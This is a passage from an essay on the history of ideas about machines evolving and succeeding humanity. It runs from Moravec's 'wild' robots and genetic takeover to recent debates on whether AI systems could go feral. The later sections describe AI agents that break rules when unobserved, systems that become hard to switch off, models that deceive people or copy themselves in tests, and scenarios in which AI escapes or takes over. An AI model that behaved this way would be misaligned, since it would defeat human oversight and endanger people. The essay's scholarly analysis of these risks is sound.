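People inherit genes from their parents and a growing stock of knowledge from teachers, books and computers. Moravec argued that this knowledge would soon no longer depend on human genes. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could pass from machine to machine, and human DNA would be, in his words, "out of a job". He called this change a genetic takeover, and used the phrase in the title of a 1989 chapter, *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*. The term comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that life began with clay crystals and that DNA later replaced them.

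On this view, the robots are children because they inherit what people have learned. An online preview of *Robot* describes them as "ourselves in more potent form" and recommends that humanity give them every advantage, then bow out when it can no longer contribute. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, also took up the idea of mind children in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994).

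Moravec had two further reasons to welcome the change. One was that much of what a person has learned disappears at death, although their genes usually survive in relatives. People might avoid this loss by becoming machines themselves. In *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation, and the patient can press a button to compare each layer with the original. Rucker's robots had shown less consideration for the person whose mind they copied. Moravec's other reason was that sooner or later a comet or a disease might destroy any species that could not change itself radically.

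### Programs that spread by themselves

*Mind Children* discusses computer viruses as well as robots. A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, which people then spread by running or sharing them. Spafford, in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, dates the first ones to 1981 and considers whether they are alive. Viruses certainly replicate, but most copy themselves exactly, so new variants come mainly from programmers. Efforts to remove viruses can still cause natural selection among them.

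Suppose a million copies of a computer virus are in circulation, and 1,000 of them belong to a variant that antivirus software cannot recognize. The software removes 999 in every 1,000 of the others, leaving 999 ordinary copies and all 1,000 of the variant. This raises the variant's share from 0.1% to about half. If the survivors multiply back to a million, a second cleanup raises it to 99.9%. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, gives the general rule that the replicators best at escaping destruction are the ones that reproduce.

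Moravec also expected parasites among advanced machines, and thought many would start as parts of larger machines. He does not explain how, but the greedy robots in Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* suggest one way this could happen. If a mind makes extra copies of whichever component seems to be in demand, a component that exaggerates the demand for itself will multiply. Moravec's machines also trade skills and even whole personalities, which would let such a component spread from one mind to another.

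### Tame machines and wild ones

Moravec separates "tame" intelligences, which people can induce to support them, from "wild" ones beyond human constraint. A robot company on Earth would have immensely powerful programs for planning, but much simpler programs would determine which outcomes it prefers. People would write the law into these simpler programs, perhaps all of corporate law with human rights and antitrust rules. The company would then not want to cheat. It might still find creative interpretations of the law, so Moravec allows for a period of tuning. Law-abiding companies would act together against a rogue, and any company that grew too large would have to split up.

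People could improve their bodies and minds within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to leave Earth and give up the vote, the pension and police protection in return for enough money to settle in space.

Companies would also send machines into space, because taxes on large or dangerous plants would be high on Earth and research would need a lot of room. A small seed colony could grow into a laboratory on an asteroid. If its parent company then went bankrupt, the laboratory would keep running with nobody in charge. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He calls these abandoned company divisions and the emigrant humans "Exes". The divisions still have their built-in laws at first, but the laws rarely apply to what they encounter, and there are no voters to insist on keeping them.

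Bankruptcy, which removes companies that serve people badly from the economy on Earth, would free the machines those companies had in space. The wild population would therefore descend partly from the machines of companies that had failed with human customers.

Among the Exes, a machine that falls behind its neighbors is likely to be eaten, meaning that another takes over its matter, energy and useful ideas. Even so, Moravec expects little open war, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces." If two of three equally strong machines fight until each has lost 30% of its strength, the third is then over 40% stronger than either. This discourages fights between equals, but not attacks on much weaker machines, which barely weaken the attacker.

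Moravec also expects Exes to benefit from a good reputation, which would let them keep trading and joining ventures. People can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, he writes, but an Ex could remember its dealings with billions, so a cheat would soon run out of partners.

### Paying rent in cyberspace

*Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes what happens when most territory already has an owner. If a civilization spreads from its home star at the same speed in every direction, 27% of its territory lies within one light year of the edge when it has gone ten light years, but only 0.3% does at 1,000 light years. Most minds then live far from the frontier, and they prosper by getting more computation out of the matter already available. Moravec expects this to turn the inhabited universe into a vast computer network.

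The network could hold an enormous number of minds. Moravec puts a human mind at up to 10¹⁵ bits, and a mind with a simulated body and surroundings at 10¹⁸. If a hundred atoms stored one bit, he calculates, the solar system could hold 10³⁰ cities of a million people each. But minds could copy themselves, and ten billion of them, doubling every year, would fill this space in 87 years.

Minds in this world sell their work for memory and processing time. Those that earn too little shrink until they disappear, or merge with others. By Moravec's figures, a human who keeps a simulated body needs a thousand times as much memory as the bare mind. That human would also be slow, because the simulation would have to present every program as an animal or every account as a pile of gold. Moravec compares such a person to a diver in a heavy suit among dolphins.

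He describes how a human might try to keep up:

1. The person gives up the simulated body and keeps only the sights, smells and other sensations that he or she actually notices.
2. This is still slower than the artificial minds, so the person buys programs from them to replace some ways of thinking.
3. Further replacements follow, until no trace of a human mind remains.

Every step is a sensible purchase, and nobody has to want the final result. Someone with a large fortune could refuse, but would own a shrinking share of the network if everyone else kept reinvesting. A few humans might also make a living by selling human-flavored art.

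Moravec's essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" ends with minds so powerful that they can re-create human history in full detail whenever they think about it. He concludes that the present moment is almost certainly such a re-creation, and that people can only "wallow in the scenery", a phrase that presumably explains the title.

### What evolves when minds edit themselves

In Moravec's forecasts, a mind can change without having offspring. He writes that Exes will propagate "less by reproduction than reconstruction", so what counts as inheritance is not obvious.

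| What a mind does | What varies | What is inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | Nothing, apart from errors | Everything, including all it has learned |
| Edits itself | Whatever it decides to change | The parts it leaves alone |
| Merges with another | The combination of parts | Some of each partner, though neither continues separately |

Copying a machine mind passes on all its acquired traits, which is the fullest form of Lamarckian inheritance, and editing one is deliberate redesign. Like Lem, Moravec notes that designers can change materials freely, as radio makers did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors but kept the same basic circuit.

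Competition for memory, energy and matter selects among machine minds, but natural selection also requires accurate copying. A mind that rewrites most of itself every few months would lose its useful traits long before they could spread.

Moravec expects each mind to have two parts, a detailed design that changes all the time and a "constitution" of basic principles that it hardly ever questions. He thinks minds will need such principles because they cannot predict all the consequences of their own conduct. Constitutions would still vary a little, through accidents, long study or borrowing from other minds, and those that worked well would become more common as the others died out. Moravec calls constitutions both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world.

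The constitution is thus the replicator, and it meets Lewontin's conditions as long as minds copy it, pass it on when they divide, or adopt it from one another. If minds only grew or shrank and never passed their constitutions on, the result would be attrition alone.

### Whether foresight replaces selection

Moravec writes that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter" even when intelligence guides every change. He reasons that a mind cannot fully predict rivals more complex than itself, and that prototypes reveal only short-term problems. Minds will therefore make different bets about the future, and the minds that happen to be right will be the ancestors of later generations.

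This argument becomes weaker as prediction improves. If all minds could foresee perfectly and wanted the same thing, they would choose equally good designs, and selection would have few differences to act on. But selection could still act on differences in what they want. Suppose two kinds of mind are equally intelligent and start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends half its income on poetry and grows by 5%. After a century, the first kind owns 99% of the total.

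The poets can foresee this, but that does not make them grow faster. If they give up poetry, they only do sooner what selection would have done later. They can stop this kind of selection only if they persuade the others to accept a limit on growth and the competitors can enforce it.

### Objections to the succession

*No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a New Yorker review of *Mind Children*, objects that Moravec avoids the question of whether machines can have minds like people's. Moravec calls a robot's success signals "pleasure" and its danger signals "pain", and soon drops the quotation marks. In one of his examples, a robot keeps saying "knock knock" at a closed door, and a weak pain signal for each repetition eventually makes it stop. Moravec says the robot has acquired the ability to become bored. The signal explains why the robot stops, but it does not show whether the robot feels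 anything.

Platt reports that Moravec replied by asking how anyone could prove that a robot is not conscious if it acts conscious and says it is. But nobody could prove that it is conscious either, and the doubt matters a great deal if robots are to replace people, because a universe full of robots that feel nothing would contain nobody to enjoy it. Competition might not preserve consciousness, either, if it used memory without helping machines compete. Moravec worried less about this because he thought consciousness arose easily. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he credits even a chess program with a consciousness of "pure chess".

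He also expected the robots to keep many human values, since they would start from human programs and a decent reputation would help them trade. "Why choose to become a psychopath?" he asked. But concern for reputation mainly protects those who have something to offer, and the pensioners on Earth would have very little. Moravec did not really expect shared values to save them, and he told Platt that humanity would probably not last long once the wild machines wanted the planet, though the takeover would be "swift and painless". The machines would then re-create people in simulations, out of interest in their own origins.

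Others found the forecast repellent even if the robots did carry on human culture. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas. *Robot* later alarmed Bill Joy (2000). Leithauser objected that mortality shapes human life and art so deeply that people who never died might not be human.

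Moravec answered that the robots would not mean humanity's extinction, any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The comparison leaves out that the parents would have died anyway, and that their children do not take over the planet while the parents are still using it. When Platt asked about people who did not want this future, Moravec first said they would get used to it, and then that the market would give everyone a choice about each new robot. But a family that buys a cleaning robot is not choosing for robots to succeed humanity, just as Lem's car buyers do not choose the traffic.

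Moravec doubted that anybody could stop the process. He compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, and said that most people would starve if technology went backward. Yet his plan for Earth contains many restraints. When Platt objected that the plan relied on a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first, Moravec agreed that the system was unstable, and said that writing the laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

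Some of those restraints could extend to space. The law could require every company to arrange for another to take over its distant laboratories if it failed, which would prevent the main way Moravec's machines become wild. The rule would have to work almost every time. If a thousand companies had laboratories in space and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing control of them each year, the chance of at least one escape in a century would be about 63%.

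But an escape need not be final. Moravec suggests that the companies on Earth could defend the planet, and they would start with a large advantage. If their economy were a million times the size of the escaped laboratory, a laboratory that doubled every year would need twenty years to catch up, even if the economy did not grow.

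## What later writing on AI risk took from these works

A recent warning about AI may resemble an old story even if its writer never read the story, since two people who know Darwin's theory can easily have the same idea about machines. A citation is better evidence of influence because it shows that the writer at least knew the earlier work. A writer's own account of how a book changed his or her mind is stronger evidence still. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, gave such an account of books by Moravec and Drexler.

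### The books that alarmed Bill Joy

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dates his unease to autumn 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Around the same time, Joy found Moravec's *Robot* and began trying out passages on his friends.

Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America. When the isthmus of Panama rose, he wrote, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years, although their metabolisms and nervous systems were only slightly better. He argued that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, where robot companies would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Most of the large marsupial predators actually died out before their northern counterparts arrived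 in numbers, but the economic argument doesn't depend on this history. Joy took the forecast seriously but rejected the comfort Moravec found in it, writing that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

Drexler's warnings took longer to affect Joy. He read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s, and it left him calm, because if nanotechnology was coming anyway, he didn't need to stay up all night solving problems. He used to ask people to design a vampire with nanotechnology as homework, and an antidote for extra credit. Physicists then convinced him that the technology might not work. In the summer of 1999 another physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical, which changed his opinion of whether anyone could build the machines, and he reread the book. He was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers, and some of Drexler's safeguards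 now struck him as naive.

Joy took images from fiction, but it was engineers who alarmed him. He had read Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* as a boy, and he mentions Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* and the Borg of *Star Trek*, a hive of creatures that are part machine. He asks himself why such stories had never made him more concerned, and blames people's habit of quickly accepting whatever is new. He had also thought of intelligent robots as science fiction until someone he respected gave him a date for their arrival.

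Joy took from Moravec and Drexler mainly the danger that machines could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he writes, but "one bot can become many". He mentions robots that make evolved copies of themselves, but natural selection has little part in his argument. He proposes giving up the most dangerous research, as the United States gave up biological weapons. He rejects Drexler's idea of a shield of defensive nanomachines because the shield might attack the living world, much as an immune system can attack its own body. Samuel Butler had gone further in an 1863 letter, urging people to destroy every machine. Joy quotes the historian George Dyson's book *Darwin Among the Machines*, which takes its title from Butler's letter.

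### Selection without copying errors

The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried more about which kinds of future beings would multiply most than about how fast they would multiply. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) takes up the question behind the dispute over space probes. He cites Sagan and Newman, Brin's survey, and a book by Tipler and John Barrow, and he thanks Tipler and Newman for comments. In a companion essay, he cites Tipler's 1980 paper and Drexler. He credits the main idea to Carl Feynman, who suggested that selection might determine how colonists behave at the frontier.

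In Hanson's model, colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch seeds toward other stars. Whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it. Selection acts on how long colonists wait before launching. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new colony has enough resources for one seed and doubles its resources every ten years. A flight of ten light years takes twenty years, and one seed in a thousand survives.

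| Wait before launching | Seeds launched | Average number that survive | Average speed of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 years | 512 | 0.5 | The line dies out |
| 100 years | 1,024 | 1 | 8.3% of the speed of light |
| 110 years | 2,048 | 2 | 7.7% |
| 150 years | 32,768 | 33 | 5.9% |

After 10,000 years, the line that waits 100 years before launching is 833 light years from home, while the line that waits 150 years is only 588 light years away. Colonists who wait longer leave far more offspring per generation, but they find the stars ahead of them occupied. Colonists who launch as soon as they can just replace themselves therefore dominate the frontier. Selection also favors tougher seeds. Hanson calculates that if only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a flight, about one in a million will survive among seeds that penetrate twice as far, so at the frontier a trillion ordinary seeds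 are worth no more than a million of the tougher ones.

Hanson compares the spread of colonists in his model to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on. A few impatient colonists are enough to produce this pattern. Sagan and Newman had argued that only peaceful civilizations last long enough to settle the galaxy. Hanson regards their argument as the kind of intuition about society that economic theory should replace.

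The colonists have to differ from one another, but the differences need not come from mutation. Somebody on a mailing list suggested that mutation would produce squatters who settled behind the frontier. Hanson found this plausible but thought it unclear how much such colonists would mutate. Error correction of the kind Wiley proposed for probes would not help if the first colonists already disagreed, because it would preserve both impatience and prudence. The conclusion depends much more on the assumption that nobody can enforce ownership of empty stars than on mutation.

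Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applies similar reasoning to minds that people have copied into computers. He cites Hanson, Drexler, *Mind Children* and *Robot*, and the only novel he cites is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In his example, a copied mind rents the ability to do arithmetic instead of having its own, then rents language, and finally rents a program that makes its decisions. Minds that keep doing everything themselves lose ground to those that rent. Moravec had described almost the same series of purchases in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which Bostrom doesn't cite. Bostrom's references show that he knew Moravec's work, but not that he got this idea from it.

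Moravec welcomed the minds that such a process would produce as heirs. Bostrom asks whether they would be conscious. If they were not, he writes, a rich and ingenious civilization would in a sense be uninhabited. In his second scenario, the minds are conscious but work without rest, because music, friendship and games no longer help anyone compete. The peacock's tail persists because it works as a display, but he doubts that poetry would survive for the same reason, since an auditor could certify a mind's abilities more efficiently.

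Bostrom also cites Drexler for the idea that encryption can stop a replicator from evolving, but says this would not be enough for minds, because new kinds of mind can arise when people combine modules, learn or grow up, and some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could. He therefore wants to change which traits give an advantage, for example by taxing outsourcing.

In the earlier example, the poets lose ground to minds that reinvest everything. A tax that halved the other minds' growth would let the poets keep their share, but a country without the tax would then outgrow the poets' country. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution permanently. He admits that a singleton could be oppressive and permanent.

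### Competition among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety applies natural selection to AI systems. Companies were already selling such systems when he wrote, whereas Bostrom's copied minds do not exist. Hendrycks starts by arguing that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, because they differ in their goals and abilities, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread more widely than others. He interprets resemblance broadly, so a system that engineers train from scratch still inherits something if they reuse an earlier design or the same data. Like Lem's cars, the systems do not have to build one another, because companies copy them.

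He then argues that competition between companies and between armies will weaken human control over which systems spread, and that natural selection tends to favor selfishness. He calls behavior selfish if it helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company orders its AI agent never to break the law, and another orders its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will adopt agents like it.

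Hendrycks also compares a system that is easy to switch off with one that a business has built into its daily work. Suppose each kind starts with half the market. Every year customers replace 30% of the systems that are easy to switch off but only 10% of the embedded ones, and they choose replacements in proportion to what is already in use. After ten years, 89% of the systems will be hard to remove, even though nobody wanted that.

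He finds some evidence in the history of AI that competition reduces safety. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became much stronger, but its decisions are harder to explain. Developers accepted being less able to explain the program because they wanted performance.

However, his definition of selfishness weakens the conclusion. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. An obedient system might do that because its owner asked. Even if natural selection makes AI systems selfish in this sense, they need not deceive or resist anyone.

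Hendrycks proposes that developers design AI agents' motivations carefully, limit what the agents can do and inspect their internal workings. He also wants institutions that encourage cooperation, including an "AI Leviathan", whose name recalls the sovereign that keeps the peace in Thomas Hobbes's political theory. Moravec had similarly expected law-abiding robot companies to act together against any that went rogue.

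The two disagree about the outcome. Hendrycks rejects the view that machines are humanity's rightful heirs, which he attributes to more recent supporters such as the Google co-founder Larry Page and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He adds that unrestrained evolution could also harm the machines by locking them in endless arms races.

### Domesticated or feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) replied that AI development is closer to farming than to life in the wild. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian and becomes less so as intelligent agents take more control of it. Farm animals still meet Lewontin's conditions, but the farmer decides which of them breed and may prefer docile ones.

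In the example of the two kinds of AI system, if customers still replace only 10% of the embedded systems a year but always choose an easily removed system as the replacement, the embedded kind will fall from half the market to 17% in ten years. Deliberate choice reverses the earlier result, even though the embedded systems still last longer. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

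In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that machines might soon evolve beyond their makers' designs. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Ray's Tierra is an ecosystem, though a sealed one. The paper's most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, which keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a new version, and tests the result. The programs also get better at improving the system itself.

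Müller and colleagues think that such methods are gradually moving toward an ecosystem. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026, Boudry objects that human designers set the tests that largely determine which programs reproduce. This arrangement resembles Cobb Anderson's laboratory in Rucker's *Software* more than the novel's Moon, where the robots compete for chips. Boudry also answers the biologists' other objections in the essay.

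| Objection by Müller and colleagues | Boudry's answer |
|---|---|
| Farmers select for milk or fur. Developers select for intelligence, which narrows the gap that lets people keep control. | Chess programs have far surpassed people and are no harder to control. |
| Anyone can copy and modify an openly available model, so control is not centralized. | Thousands of independent farmers bred crops and dogs, in many different directions. |
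| Companies may select for docility, but later users may select for grabbing attention or evading filters. | Those traits still serve human purposes, including bad ones. |
| Some AI models already deceive people. | Models imitate deception in human writing, and companies retrain them when they do it. |

The chess comparison is too weak to support Boudry's argument. A chess program can only choose moves, so it can't escape control however well it plays, whereas an agent that writes software and sends messages has many ways to do so. His point about independent breeders is better, but Lem's example of car buyers shows its limits. None of the buyers chose the resulting traffic, and customers with very different tastes might likewise all end up with systems that are hard to replace.

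*Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, supports Boudry on deception. It attributes apparent self-preservation in AI models to imitation of human behavior in their training data, and finds that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which such drives would emerge. If so, the models inherited the behavior from people, much as Moravec expected machines to inherit human culture. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that deception gives a system leverage over people wherever it comes from.

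They also argue that breeding can go wrong, because people can test only how a complex system behaves and will miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, ten thousand tests have a 1% chance of revealing this, while a billion uses will produce about a thousand failures. They add that AI models have copied themselves in tests, sometimes without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but a system would need the ability in order to reproduce outside human control.

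Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He predicts a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems hunting the feral ones. He finds it reassuring that parasites, which need their hosts, rarely drive them to extinction. But machines that could run their own power stations and chip factories would not need people.

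### Faster inheritance and shared evolution

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, explains that evolving AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to how bacteria copy resistance genes from quite different bacteria. A language model might predict which ability it needs to survive, then find code for it and add it. In Moravec's earlier forecasts, minds also redesign themselves, and competition determines which designs last.

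The institute reports that the biologists want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction. But regulators first have to know which systems to control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose measurable limits and an "evolvability risk assessment". The assessment would cover the whole system around a model, because a model that cannot copy itself may be part of a system that copies it.

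*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes other biologists' research on whether people and AI could evolve together into a single "evolutionary individual", a change comparable to the origin of complex cells. heise online's *Research* quotes one of the researchers, Hochberg, as saying that this would be "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening", although the members often lose some autonomy in such changes. In *Erewhon*, Butler had imagined a society of machines that reproduces with people as its pollinators. The similarity between the ideas does not by itself show that the researchers drew on Butler.

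### Lem, Dick and credit in hindsight

Joy, Hanson and Bostrom mention neither Lem nor Dick. Freitas and Merkle discuss Dick's "Autofac" in their engineering survey of self-replicating machines, but they present it as an early appearance of an idea, not as the source of any design.

Much of Lem's credit for foreseeing swarms and autonomous weapons has also come in hindsight. Hayles's foreword, which calls his vision prescient, appeared in 2020, and Robin Murphy reviewed *Peace on Earth* for roboticists in 2022. By then engineers had been building swarms of small robots for years. Lem modeled his weapons on wasps, cockroaches and locusts, and engineers can study the same animals without reading him. A diplomat who wants to ban weapons that choose their own targets may have read "Second Variety", but could also have learned the danger from land mines, which kill children as well as soldiers.

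There is better evidence that the older works influenced one another. Lem read Dick, Rucker built a novel around a passage from Gödel, and Freitas and Merkle think Anderson got his sea rafts from Moore's article.

Taylor and Dorin argue that today's debate about evolving machines continues one that began in the 1860s, and that people who mention its history rarely look back further than the first digital computers. They are right that the questions are old, but writers can arrive at the same question independently. Dneprov, for example, had his crabs fight over metal without having read Marshall's unpublished paper, in which machines compete for fuel.
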